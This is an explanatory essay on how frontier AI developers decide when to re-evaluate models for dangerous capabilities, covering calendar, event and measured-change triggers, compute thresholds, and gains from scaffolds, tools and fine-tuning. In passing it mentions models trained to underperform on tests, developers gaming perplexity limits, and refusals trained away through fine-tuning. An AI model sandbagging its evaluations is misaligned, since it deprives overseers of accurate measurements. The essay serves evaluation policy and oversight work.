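# When to re-evaluate an AI model: triggers based on capability change instead of the calendar

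## Why an evaluation result goes out of date

A capability evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do. The companies that build the most advanced ("frontier") models test them for a few dangerous abilities, mainly help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. The results help the companies decide whether to release a model and what protections to put around it. Most testing happens before release, but the model then stays in use for months while people train it further, connect it to new tools and find better ways of using it. At some point, the original result no longer describes the system people are using.

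A re-evaluation rule needs a trigger, which is a condition fixed in advance that obliges someone to run another test. The simplest trigger is a date. The others depend on something changing, so whoever designs the rule has to know what can change.

### What a test measures

A language model takes in text and produces text, so it can't attack a practice server on its own. To test it for a skill like hacking, testers have to add a scaffold, which is software that passes the model's commands to a computer, feeds back the output and lets the model try again.

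METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a running record kept by an independent evaluation organisation, describes one such test. The testers connect a new model and use a small set of practice tasks to choose a scaffold and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. They then run every task in a larger set six times, with limits on time and tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). Afterwards, people check suspicious runs for cheating and check whether the token budget was large enough. The process usually takes at least one to two weeks.

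Each of those choices can change the score. *SpecPath* (2026), a study of coding agents, gave its main agent 1,200 seconds per task and notes that a timeout can turn nearly complete work into a failure. The study therefore treats the model, scaffold, prompts, tools, retry policy and budget as one "agent configuration", and compares results only within a configuration. A dangerous-capability result likewise needs a label giving its configuration, along with its date. The baseline for measuring later change is the model and configuration covered by the last thorough round of testing.

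### Thresholds, screening and the safety buffer

A hypothetical company has a model that writes software. The company worries that the model could become able to break into a small firm's network without human help, and has decided that any model with this ability needs stronger safeguards. That level of ability is the capability threshold. No test measures it directly, so the company's security experts build 100 practice break-ins and judge that a model solving 60 of them has probably reached the threshold. In January the model solves 25, using a standard scaffold, a command line and a budget of $20 per attempt.

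The break-ins are one part of a full assessment, the complete set of dangerous-capability evaluations and expert judgement on which a deployment decision rests. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, explains why a full assessment is slow. Automated tests run fairly quickly but often give an incomplete picture. Stronger evidence comes from experts who probe the model by hand and from uplift studies, which compare how people do at a task with and without the model's help.

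The company also keeps a screening test of 20 automated break-ins, which runs overnight and is used only to decide whether a full assessment is necessary. Another common approach is to compare a new model with an earlier one, which the Frontier Model Forum calls a relative capability assessment. If the new model scores consistently lower on the relevant benchmarks than a model already judged safe enough to release, the developer can infer that the new one is acceptable too. This inference depends on choosing benchmarks that track the danger, and the Forum warns that a model can look ordinary on general tests while improving in a narrow, risky domain.

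The company wants to know that it needs better safeguards before a model reaches 60, so it sets the alarm at 40. The gap of 20 break-ins is the safety buffer. A model that scores 39 doesn't set off the alarm, but it reaches the threshold if it gains 21. The rule is therefore only as reliable as the company's judgment that nothing will add 21 break-ins before the next test, so the company has to choose the size of the buffer and the timing of that test together. The January score could also be too low. If the test missed 10 break-ins the model could have solved, half the buffer is already used up.

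### Four ways a result goes stale

**The weights change.** Weights are the numbers that training sets inside a model, and fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) alters them. If the invented company trains its model on a few thousand reports of security flaws in March, the January score belongs to a different model. Today a change of weights is usually a separate event that the person doing the training can log, but that may not last. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) discusses continual learning, in which a model's weights keep changing while it is in use. Current models are mostly static because learning new tasks tends to erase old ones. If developers solve that problem, there will be no clear point where one model ends and the next begins.

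**The surrounding system changes.** A model can become more capable without any change to its weights if someone gives it a better scaffold, more tools or a larger budget. Goemans and colleagues use "non-model gains" for capability improvements that don't come from a better base model. One of their examples is Big Sleep, a Google DeepMind system that joined a language model to a code browser and a debugger. They credit it as the first such agent to discover a zero-day, a software flaw unknown to the people who could fix it. They also say that most systems built on frontier models do not advance the frontier in a meaningful way, so a rule that demands a full assessment for every new tool would mostly produce unnecessary assessments. It is hard to pick out the few systems that do, and they argue that this gets harder as base models improve, since elaborate scaffolds gain more from a strong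 model than from a weak one.

**Access changes.** The company might let customers fine-tune the model, or publish the weights for anyone to download. The model itself stays the same, but the January testers may have assumed that an attacker could only type requests into the company's product. An attacker with the weights can train away the model's refusals or train it specifically for break-ins. The model may also reach someone with resources the testers lacked, such as a government with classified data on software vulnerabilities. Goemans and colleagues call the result "asset gain" and say its size is very hard to estimate. Their best evidence is earlier research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in training computation would have. Large gains are therefore possible, but a developer can infer little from this research about the effect of any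 particular government's data.

**Testers learn to elicit more.** Elicitation means getting a model to show the most it can do in a test. Suppose that in May a researcher finds a way of prompting the January model that raises its score from 25 to 38. The 13 extra break-ins are the elicitation delta. Real gains can be large. Goemans and colleagues report that recursive self-aggregation, a new method of using computation while a model works on its answer, brought a small open-weight model, Qwen3-4B, level with larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini.

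The line between a changed system and better elicitation is blurry, because users can soon install a scaffold that a tester discovers. But they have different implications for the old result. A January score is still correct for the January product if the company later upgrades it, whereas a tester finding a better prompt shows that the score was too low when the company recorded it, and anyone with access could have found that prompt first. OpenAI's safety policy, as quoted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), treats any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what may emerge in real use.

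In practice these events happen together. A new product release may bring new weights, a new scaffold and a larger budget on the same day. Even then, some of the old evidence stays valid. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) argues that a model update or a revised prompt reopens only the claims that depend on it, while task definitions, scoring procedures and evidence about unchanged parts can often carry over. If the invented company publishes its weights, it has to reassess what an attacker could get from the model, but it can keep its 100 break-ins. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) sorts claims by how quickly they age. It rates statements about current capability, which capability thresholds depend on, as highly perishable once a major successor appears or the testing software changes materially.

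### Calendar, event and measured-change triggers

The policies that AI companies had published by December 2025 contain examples of all three kinds of trigger, and METR collected them.

A calendar trigger calls for re-evaluation after a set time. Microsoft's policy, for example, required a first-stage test of covered models at least every six months to account for progress in fine-tuning and tooling.

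An event trigger fires when someone takes a listed action. For example, OpenAI's policy covered significant changes in how an existing model is deployed, such as enabling fine-tuning or releasing the weights, if the existing reports no longer reasonably applied as a result.

A measured-change trigger fires when a measurement crosses a set threshold. Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, committed to a full system of dangerous-capability evaluations once its models exceeded 50% accuracy on LiveCodeBench, a public programming benchmark. Some policies use effective compute instead of a test score. Effective compute is training computation adjusted for better algorithms.

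A calendar trigger doesn't require anyone to notice a change in the model, but it also takes no account of one. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that a predictable schedule may give a developer time to prepare for the evaluators, for instance by curating documents, but also that fixed dates remove the need to decide when a review is due. An event trigger can fire on the day of a change, but only if whoever wrote the list of triggers anticipated that kind of change. This works reasonably well for changes to weights, systems and access, but badly for elicitation, where the relevant event may be an outsider publishing a clever prompt.

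A trigger based on measured change comes closest to what people care about, but something else has to prompt the measurement, because a benchmark score changes only when somebody runs the benchmark. Google DeepMind's policy, for example, required a further risk assessment when a later version of a model showed a material increase in performance, and gave the end of a training run as an example of when to test for one.

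### The arithmetic of a fixed interval

The best-known measure of change in AI capability is the time horizon, which METR defines as the length of task, measured by the time a human expert would need, that an AI agent completes with a given reliability, usually 50%. A two-hour horizon at 50% reliability means that the agent has about an even chance of completing tasks that take an expert two hours, however long the agent itself takes. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, they would roughly triple in six months.

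With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(t/3.6) over t months. The last column below shows how much the answer changes if the doubling time is 10% longer or shorter.

| Months since the last test | Growth in time horizon | With the doubling time 10% longer or shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 times | 1.2 times |
| 3 | 1.8 times | 1.7 to 1.9 times |
| 6 | 3.2 times | 2.9 to 3.6 times |
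| 12 | 10 times | 8 to 13 times |

The 10% comes from ErnestScribbler (2026). *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* reanalyzed the trend, allowing for uncertainty in how long the human experts take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The time horizons of individual models were much less certain, and a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The growth factors in the table are therefore more reliable than any single model's time horizon.

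The same factor can also mean different increases in risk. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for an AI than 2-minute tasks. Extending a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. For the invented company, a horizon 3.2 times as long could mean five more break-ins or thirty, depending on where its exercises fall on this difficulty curve.

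A more basic limit is that the trend measures how fast the frontier moves across successive models, not how fast one deployed model changes. If the company keeps its January model's weights, scaffold and budget the same, the model should still solve about 25 break-ins in July, however far the frontier has moved. If someone releases a much better scaffold in February, the same model could improve sharply within a day. A six-month interval is needlessly short in the first case and far too long in the second, and the company can't tell from the 3.6-month figure which case it is in. The figure does apply to new models, so if the company keeps pace with the frontier and relies on January's assessment to cover a model it releases in July, it should expect a gap of roughly 3.2 times between the model it tested and the one it releases.

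The retesting interval for a particular system has to be based on that system's own record. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) derives one for a single firm's agent from fourteen batches of evaluations. It estimates how fast the agent's measured performance drifts for reasons the firm's change log doesn't explain, then calculates how long the firm could go without testing before that drift could hide a change as large as the biggest it had seen from a deliberate update. The result is about five weeks, even if the firm deploys nothing new, but the 95% interval is 1 to 21 weeks because fourteen batches are too few to estimate the rate of drift precisely. The study measured ordinary performance, not dangerous capability, so the five-week figure shouldn't be applied to a weapons or hacking threshold. The method could be, but a developer would need a much longer series of repeated tests on the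 same system to get an estimate precise enough to set a schedule.

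## Using training compute as a trigger

Training compute, the amount of computation used to train a model, is the easiest measurement to base a trigger on. Developers don't have to run a test to get it, and they know roughly what it will be before a large training run starts because they plan the run around it. In 2023 and 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each wrote a re-evaluation rule based on a version of this number. The rules had serious problems, mostly because training compute has become a poor predictor of what a model can do.

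### Training compute and scaling laws

Training compute is the total number of mathematical operations used to train a model. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) note that a single Nvidia A100 processor performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. At that rate, a training run of 10^26 operations would need about 530,000 of these processors running for a week. Heim and Koessler estimate the computing cost of such a run at about $70 million. They also report that the compute used to train notable models had grown about fourfold a year since 2010.

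Compute is informative because of scaling laws, which are regularities that researchers have found by training many models of different sizes. The first and usually largest stage of training is pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Its error at this task is called the loss. To calculate it, researchers take text that the model has not seen, note the probability p that the model gave to each token that actually came next, and average −log p over all the tokens. As compute C increases, loss L falls along a smooth curve, roughly

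L = a × C^(−b)

where a and b are constants fitted to earlier training runs. (This leaves out a floor below which loss can't fall.) If b is 0.05, for example, four times the compute lowers the loss by about 7%.

Models with lower loss also tend to do better on practical tasks, though this correlation is weaker. Heim and Koessler write that compute correlates with loss, loss with capabilities, and capabilities with risk. Each correlation is imperfect, and one skill can improve suddenly while loss falls gradually.

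Compute still has practical advantages over a capability test. A developer can calculate it in advance from the model's design and the amount of training data. A cloud provider can check it without seeing the weights. It is also hard to fake, since cutting compute usually makes the model worse, whereas a developer can get a low test score by training the model to do badly on the test.

Knowing a run's training compute early also helps a company schedule its testing. Suppose the baseline model took 10^25 operations and the next training run will take 5 × 10^25. The company knows on the first day that the run will reach four times the baseline when it is 80% complete, so it can book its testers for that week.

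### Effective compute

Raw compute doesn't measure improvements in algorithms. If researchers learn to reach the same loss with half the operations, their next model can use the same number of operations as their last one and match a model trained the old way with twice as many.

Effective compute is meant to fix this. The developer picks a reference training method and fits a scaling law to it. After training a new model with a newer method, the developer measures its loss and works out how much compute the reference method would have needed to reach that loss. That amount is the new model's effective compute. If the new method is three times as efficient as the reference and the run used 10^25 operations, the effective compute is 3 × 10^25.

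### The 2x, 4x and 6x rules

The earliest of the three company rules is in Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (2023), which defined "scaling" to include algorithmic improvements as well as compute. Anthropic committed to test for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold rise in effective compute, including during a training run, and every three months to catch progress in fine-tuning and tools. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, a beta version published in December 2023, called for tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. In the first version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, Google DeepMind said only that it was "aiming" to test after every sixfold rise in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress.

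These multiples lead to different amounts of testing. On a run that ends with ten times the baseline's effective compute, OpenAI's rule requires three tests along the way, at two, four and eight times the baseline. The fourfold and sixfold rules each require one.

The compute increases between tests also had to fit the safety buffer. Google DeepMind planned to design warning tests that a model would pass before it came within a sixfold rise in compute of a capability threshold. A model that just fails such a test should be at least a factor of six below the threshold, but the next test comes after a sixfold rise, when the model could be reaching the threshold, so there is no margin. Anthropic also specified a sixfold buffer but tested after every fourfold rise, which left a margin of a factor of 1.5.

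A compute trigger works only if evaluators can estimate from a test result how much more effective compute would bring the model to the threshold. In the October 2024 entry of its revision notes, Anthropic (2026) admits that its evaluations in one domain were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer. It could not make confident predictions with its techniques, so it had relied on observation and rough estimates. It judged the risk minimal while capabilities were improving smoothly with scale, but added that quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

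The same entry explains why Anthropic extended the rule's calendar interval from three months to six. It had finished one round of evaluations three days late because its teams were still improving their elicitation, and it wanted to avoid rushed, lower-quality work.

Anthropic's October 2024 policy kept the fourfold compute multiple but tied it to performance on automated tests in risky domains, which made it partly a capability trigger. By December 2025, OpenAI had dropped its twofold multiple and Google DeepMind had dropped its sixfold one, in favor of triggers such as a significant change in deployment or a material increase in performance. Google DeepMind had described its first framework as exploratory and said it expected substantial changes. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its policy around Risk Reports, which cover all of its deployed models. In its revision notes, Anthropic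 explains the longer interval and the trouble with the buffer but doesn't mention the fourfold multiple.

### How soon each trigger would fire

Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. If a company's effective compute grows by a factor of g per year, it takes 12 × ln(m) / ln(g) months to grow by a factor of m.

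If a company's raw compute stays flat, g is 6, so a fourfold effective-compute trigger fires after about nine months and a raw-compute trigger never fires. If the company instead quadruples its raw compute each year, g is 6 × 4 = 24 and the effective-compute trigger fires after about five months.

| Rise that fires the trigger | Effective compute, with raw compute flat | Effective compute, with raw compute growing 4x a year | Raw compute, growing 4x a year |
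|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 4.6 months | 2.6 months | 6 months |
| 4x | 9.3 months | 5.2 months | 12 months |
| 6x | 12 months | 6.8 months | 15.5 months |

Like the time-horizon trend, these times apply to the models a company could train next, not to one already in use.

The table also depends heavily on the sixfold estimate. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. They found that better data improved efficiency 12-fold over that period and better models improved it 3.7-fold. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold in six years, or slightly less than twofold a year. At that rate, with raw compute flat, a fourfold trigger would take more than two years to fire, instead of nine months.

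One reason for the gap may be that Patel and Han used at most 10^19 operations per model, a ten-millionth of a 10^26 run. Many algorithmic improvements help more in larger runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers for mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the model processes each token. It might improve efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10^20 operations and by a factor of 4 in a run of 10^25. A company that measured the gain in small experiments would then find almost none, even though the gain in its full-size run would set off a fourfold trigger.

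### The trouble with measuring effective compute

Effective compute is an estimate based on performance, although it looks like a count of operations. Heim and Koessler point out that developers don't agree on which performance measure to use or when to take it. A trigger based on capability test scores requires the testing that using compute was supposed to avoid. Loss is easier to measure and changes more smoothly, but it is less directly related to the dangers the rule is meant to address. With either measure, developers can't calculate effective compute until they have a model to test, so it lacks the main advantage of raw compute.

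Small errors in loss also become large errors in effective compute. With b at 0.05, as in the earlier example, a 1% error in loss changes the estimate by about 22%. A 3.5% error changes it by a factor of two, which is enough on its own to set off OpenAI's original trigger.

The bigger problem is that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model attempts tasks and training reinforces the attempts that score well. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, makes this point in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and published the company's own loss figures alongside it. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical pretraining loss, so a trigger based on loss would have treated them as the same model, but they scored 130, 133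 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capability tests.

OpenAI's models show the same thing over a longer period. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that pretraining loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. The blog concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training (everything done to a model after pretraining) and the move to reasoning models. Some of the flatness could come from OpenAI changing how it splits text into tokens, which affects the loss. Even so, capability grew a lot in those years, and a trigger based on pretraining loss might have missed most of the gains.

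Since then the mismatch has reversed. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) examined the loss of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed set of text from the company's codebase. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. Radar Digital reports that measured capability did not speed up as much, and that researchers have not agreed on why. A trigger set at a fixed fall in loss would now fire about seven times as often as before, even though capability is changing much less than seven times as fast.

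OpenAI released those figures as part of a proposal in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, where Pachocki (2026) argues that developers should use perplexity, another way of expressing loss, to compare models and set shared safety standards. Companies would test more thoroughly as their models reached an agreed level of loss, which would partly revive the compute trigger. The agreed level would be hard to apply across companies. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token even if its models are no better at predicting the text.

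A developer could also game the perplexity measure. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a highly capable model that never produces the letter Z. Its perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite, because it gives zero probability to tokens that occur there. Auditors would notice that trick but might miss a subtler one. Larsen and colleagues still support perplexity limits as part of a wider scheme.

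### Compute that the count misses

An operation spent on reinforcement learning can add far more capability than one spent on pretraining. This limits how well a count of operations can replace loss as a trigger, even if the count includes reinforcement learning. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high, a reasoning model that was probably built on it. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on a set of difficult science questions and from 50% to 95% on hard mathematics problems. Some of this gain came from letting the model think for longer. Epoch AI estimates that the reasoning training took less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pretraining, and that the same compute spent on more pretraining would have made almost no difference.

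DeepSeek's R1-Zero is a cleaner case, since its scores come from the start and end of a single reinforcement-learning run. Its score on a mathematics competition rose from 10% to 71%. The run used about a fifth as much compute as pretraining, so total compute rose by a factor of about 1.2, which is too little to set off even a trigger set at a doubling of compute.

In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher", and the student learns much more per operation than it would from ordinary text. Epoch AI's example is DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the compute used to train the teacher. Most rules count only the student's training run, so with the teacher as the baseline, they would treat DistilBERT as a 33-fold fall in compute.

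Training data can hide compute in a similar way. Microsoft trained phi-4 partly on text that GPT-4o wrote, and producing that text took about a quarter as much compute as Epoch AI attributes to phi-4's pretraining. Developers also train separate reward models to score a model's attempts during reinforcement learning. Compute rules usually don't count the compute used to train these reward models either, although the quality of their scores affects what the final model learns.

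Companies also reuse models. Suppose a developer takes a model that required 5 × 10^25 operations and trains it for another 10^25. If the count restarts from zero, the new model appears to have used a fifth as much compute as the old one. If the count is cumulative, compute has risen by a factor of 1.2. Neither figure would set off a fourfold trigger, even though the extra training could have been chosen to improve a dangerous skill. A rule based on compute therefore has to specify where the count begins, and it probably needs a much lower limit for modified models. The EU, for example, uses one-third of the original training compute. No limit on training compute will detect gains from a better scaffold.

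Frontier models need less compute than many people assumed. Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier, and credits rapid algorithmic progress. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports a clarification from Anthropic that the figure includes reinforcement learning. A US executive order, since revoked, set its reporting threshold at 10^26 operations, so a trigger at that level would have missed most of these models. It might still have caught the largest, since a reply to backslashN notes that "most" allows for Anthropic's strongest models having used more.

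### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds accept much of this. Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk and argue that it should serve only as an initial filter. In their view, crossing the threshold should lead to inexpensive, provisional steps such as notifying a regulator and running evaluations, and the safeguards required should depend on the evaluation results. They compare this to how the US Environmental Protection Agency carries out a full risk assessment only after finding that the concentration of a contaminant exceeds a set level. Epoch AI similarly thinks that compute can still help identify which models deserve scrutiny, because the most capable models will probably keep coming from the developers who spend the most on compute.

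Using training compute as a first filter is a good answer to the complaint that compute thresholds catch harmless models, because a false alarm leads only to one unnecessary round of tests. It is a weaker answer to the problem of missed models, because a model below the threshold may not be examined any further.

Whether the filter misses much depends on how much post-training can improve a model. Heim and Koessler cited estimates that post-training improvements can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. But they recommended counting only pretraining compute, because fine-tuning typically used about 1% as much and recounting it for every modified version would be impractical. They also expected that post-training would rarely let a model overtake others with far more pretraining.

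That expectation has not held up well. Radar Digital reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining result than o3 but scored 137 on Anthropic's index, against 149 for o3. The comparison is rough because the index scores came from different test configurations. Still, a filter based on pretraining would have ranked GPT-4.5 as more urgent to test than o3.

Heim and Koessler mainly advised regulators on which new models to examine. They considered effective compute unsuitable for regulation but useful inside companies, for example for deciding when to test during a training run. That is probably still the best use of a compute trigger. A large new run is easy to anticipate, and a fourfold rise over the baseline is a good reason to test, but a smaller rise doesn't justify skipping a test. If the hypothetical company from the previous section fine-tunes its January model on reports of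 security flaws, compute may rise by only 1%, even if the model can now complete twice as many break-ins.

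## Deciding which fine-tunes, scaffolds and tools count as a change

New scaffolds and small fine-tunes add little or no training compute, so a re-evaluation rule needs another way to catch them. A company may edit its product daily, which makes a full assessment after every change impractical. The rule therefore has to specify in advance which changes the company can ignore, which need a screening test and which need a full assessment.

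### Systems gain and asset gain

Goemans and colleagues sort non-model gains into three types. Inference gain comes from letting a model use more computation on each task. Systems gain comes from what people add after a model's standard training, such as tools, elaborate prompts, scaffolds and fine-tuning for a narrow use. Asset gain comes from resources the testers lacked, which may include data, decryption keys or military hardware.

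The term "non-model" is slightly misleading because it includes narrow fine-tuning, which changes the weights. Checking whether the weights have changed will therefore detect systems gains from fine-tuning but miss the other kinds.

Developers struggle to anticipate systems gains because so many people can produce them. A scaffold costs far less to build than a model, and others can freely copy it once somebody publishes the method. Goemans and colleagues cite, among other examples, a complex scaffold that a Chinese state-sponsored group built around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in 2025. But they don't think adding standard tools and prompting methods changes the safety assessment of the base model, because these are now so common.

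Asset gain involves fewer people but is harder to test, because testers would need the asset. A developer can work with a national security agency that has restricted data, although results from one asset may not apply to another. The developer may never learn that a government has connected the model to a classified database, but it knows when it signs a contract to supply that government, so the contract is probably the best available trigger.

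### Compute-equivalent gain

A single scale would help in comparing these changes. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) proposed one, called compute-equivalent gain, in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. It is the training compute a model without the enhancement would need to match the enhanced model, divided by the enhanced model's training compute. If a web browser makes a model as good as one with five times its training compute, the gain is 5.

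Toolformer, for example, is a small language model that researchers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine, a calendar and two other tools. Its base model took about 1.5 × 10^22 operations to train. On tests of mathematics, factual knowledge and dates, Toolformer beat GPT-3, which took about 21 times as many (3.1 × 10^23). Because Toolformer did more than match GPT-3, the true gain could be higher than 21, and Davidson and colleagues record it as "more than 20". On translation, Toolformer showed no significant improvement despite having a translation tool, so the gain there was 1.

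The fine-tuning took about 0.1% as much compute as the original training. Most of the other enhancements in the survey required similarly little compute, and most had gains above 5.

These numbers are rough, because Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and don't have high confidence in any single estimate. Toolformer and GPT-3 also come from different model families, so the tools may not explain the whole gap. The thousandfold gain that Goemans and colleagues cite for specialised data needs particular care. The only gains that large in the survey's summary table come from training a model to follow instructions and from combining cleaned scientific data with majority voting on mathematics problems, and neither is much like giving a model a secret weapons database.

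The measure also cannot be calculated when an enhancement makes a new kind of task possible. A language model connected to laboratory robots can synthesise chemicals, but no amount of extra training compute would let a model without robots do the same. Enhancements like this are among the changes a danger rule most needs to catch. Training compute has also become a worse guide to capability, so a gain of 20 is harder to interpret today than in 2023. I would not set a trigger at a particular compute-equivalent gain, but would use the estimates as a reason to have a safety buffer, as Davidson and colleagues do.

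### How much current models gain

Several studies from 2026 kept the model fixed and changed only the scaffold. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) ran five models in three scaffolds on questions that require web research, file reading and several steps of reasoning. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) ran three models in three scaffolds on 642 programming tasks. *PolyWorkBench* (2026) tested models in up to four scaffolds on long tasks involving several languages.

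| Study | Model | Gap between best and worst scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Starace, harder questions | Claude Opus 4.7 | 28 points |
| Starace, harder questions | GPT-5.5 | 6 points |
| *PolyWorkBench* | Claude Opus 4.8 | 22.5 points |
| *PolyWorkBench* | GLM-5.1 | 0.9 points or less |
| Dan and colleagues | Inkling | 7.5 points |
| Dan and colleagues | Kimi K3 | 1.7 points |
| Dan and colleagues | GLM-5.3 | 0.9 points |

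Some of this variation comes from how the studies were done. Starace's simplest scaffold had different tools from the other two, so the 28 points may partly reflect the difference in tools. The figure also leaves out runs affected by a software fault, and counting them as wrong answers halves it to 14. In Dan and colleagues' study, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 solved at least 95% of the tasks in every scaffold, so a better scaffold could do little to raise their scores.

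The fit between model and scaffold seems to matter too. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 92% in Claude Code, which Anthropic built for its own models, and 70% in OpenAI's equivalent, Codex. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5's score fell from 68% to 34% when testers moved it from a coding scaffold to a general one. In another case it lists, cutting an agent's tools from 15 to 2 raised its success rate from 80% to 100%, so a rule triggered only by added tools would miss some improvements.

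Swapping one good scaffold for another may do very little. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared Claude Code and Codex with METR's default scaffolds and found no significant difference for either Opus 4.5 or GPT-5. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that much of the recent improvement in real-world use came from the two products and that METR's measurements miss it. Both could be right because, as METR notes, people usually check in on these products during a task, whereas METR's test tasks run without human input. A hacker working alongside a model is closer to the first situation, so METR's result is only weak evidence that a new scaffold wouldn't help a hacker.

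Evidence is mixed on whether stronger models depend less on their scaffolds. If they do, the rule could relax over time. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, offers some support. On one coding benchmark, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored from 33.6% to 53.6% depending on the scaffold, while the later Opus 4 and 4.5 ranged only from 73.2% to 77.6%. But Starace predicted this pattern before running the experiment and didn't find it. On the harder questions, after faulty runs were excluded, Anthropic's strongest model in the study gained the most.

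Tools can also make a large difference. On Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 questions at the edge of expert knowledge, LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools* lists DeepSeek-V4-Pro at 42.7% without tools and 60.0% with them. *Humanity's Last Exam*, a page of notes on Anthropic's tests, lists Claude Mythos Preview at 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with them. Anthropic's tools included web search, code execution and a way of condensing long transcripts, so we can't attribute Claude's gain to any one of them.

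*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports the most relevant measurement of fine-tuning. Before OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. They trained away its refusals, then used reinforcement learning to improve its biology and hacking skills. It got much better on many biology tests, partly because it stopped refusing to answer. The fine-tuned model still scored below OpenAI's o3 overall, and o3 was itself below the company's threshold for stronger safeguards. The researchers had not expected a dramatic change in general abilities, because gpt-oss had already been through extensive reinforcement learning.

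Fine-tuning for harmless purposes can also matter. *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (2025) found that training models on ordinary web-browsing and coding tasks made them better at those tasks but less likely to refuse harmful ones.

### What a frozen model guarantees

*Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin, 2026) argues that frozen weights guarantee an eventual ceiling but not steady behaviour below it.

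The argument concerns a coding agent that revises its own work in rounds. Suppose quality is scored from 0 to 1, the agent's first draft scores 0.5, and the best score it can reach with its current tools is 0.7. Its future gains can total at most 0.2, so the gain per round must eventually shrink toward zero. Now suppose the agent writes a script that isolates an unreliable test, and keeps the script for later rounds. It can now check fixes it couldn't check before, so the best reachable score might rise to 0.8. Progress could then speed up again, even though the model's weights haven't changed.

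This depends on two assumptions. The first is that rewriting a scaffold can expand the changes the agent can make. The second is that each set of weights has a maximum quality that no scaffold the model can build will exceed. Nobody has measured either. Even if the second is true, I don't find it very reassuring, because the maximum could be well above the capability threshold. The maximum also stops applying if the scaffold can fine-tune the model.

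Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues present two sets of data. In the first, Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku 4.5 each had four rounds to fix 55 real software problems. Sonnet's average gain per round after the first attempt fell from 0.156 to 0.068 and then 0.029. The theory predicts this pattern, but the average included problems the agent had already solved, which could add no further gain, and the unsolved ones were harder. The second set covers 401 sessions of AI-assisted programming at a software company. The amount of code changed tended to fall over a session, but it fell similarly in 9,395 sessions from before AI tools. The data show that current practice levels off, but not why.

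Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues propose, but did not run, the decisive experiment, which would fix the model and vary the scaffold. The agent would start with no tools, then gain the ability to run tests, then to search code, and finally to write and keep tools. At each step, researchers would count the tasks the agent solved at least once in many attempts. If better scaffolds never raised that number, the hypothesis would be wrong.

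Studies like Starace's don't establish whether scaffolds let an agent solve new tasks, because a higher score may only mean that the agent solves the same tasks more reliably. But more reliable hacking is also a reason to re-evaluate a model. The case for tracking scaffolds therefore rests mainly on the measured gains, and it would hold even if scaffolds didn't let agents solve new tasks.

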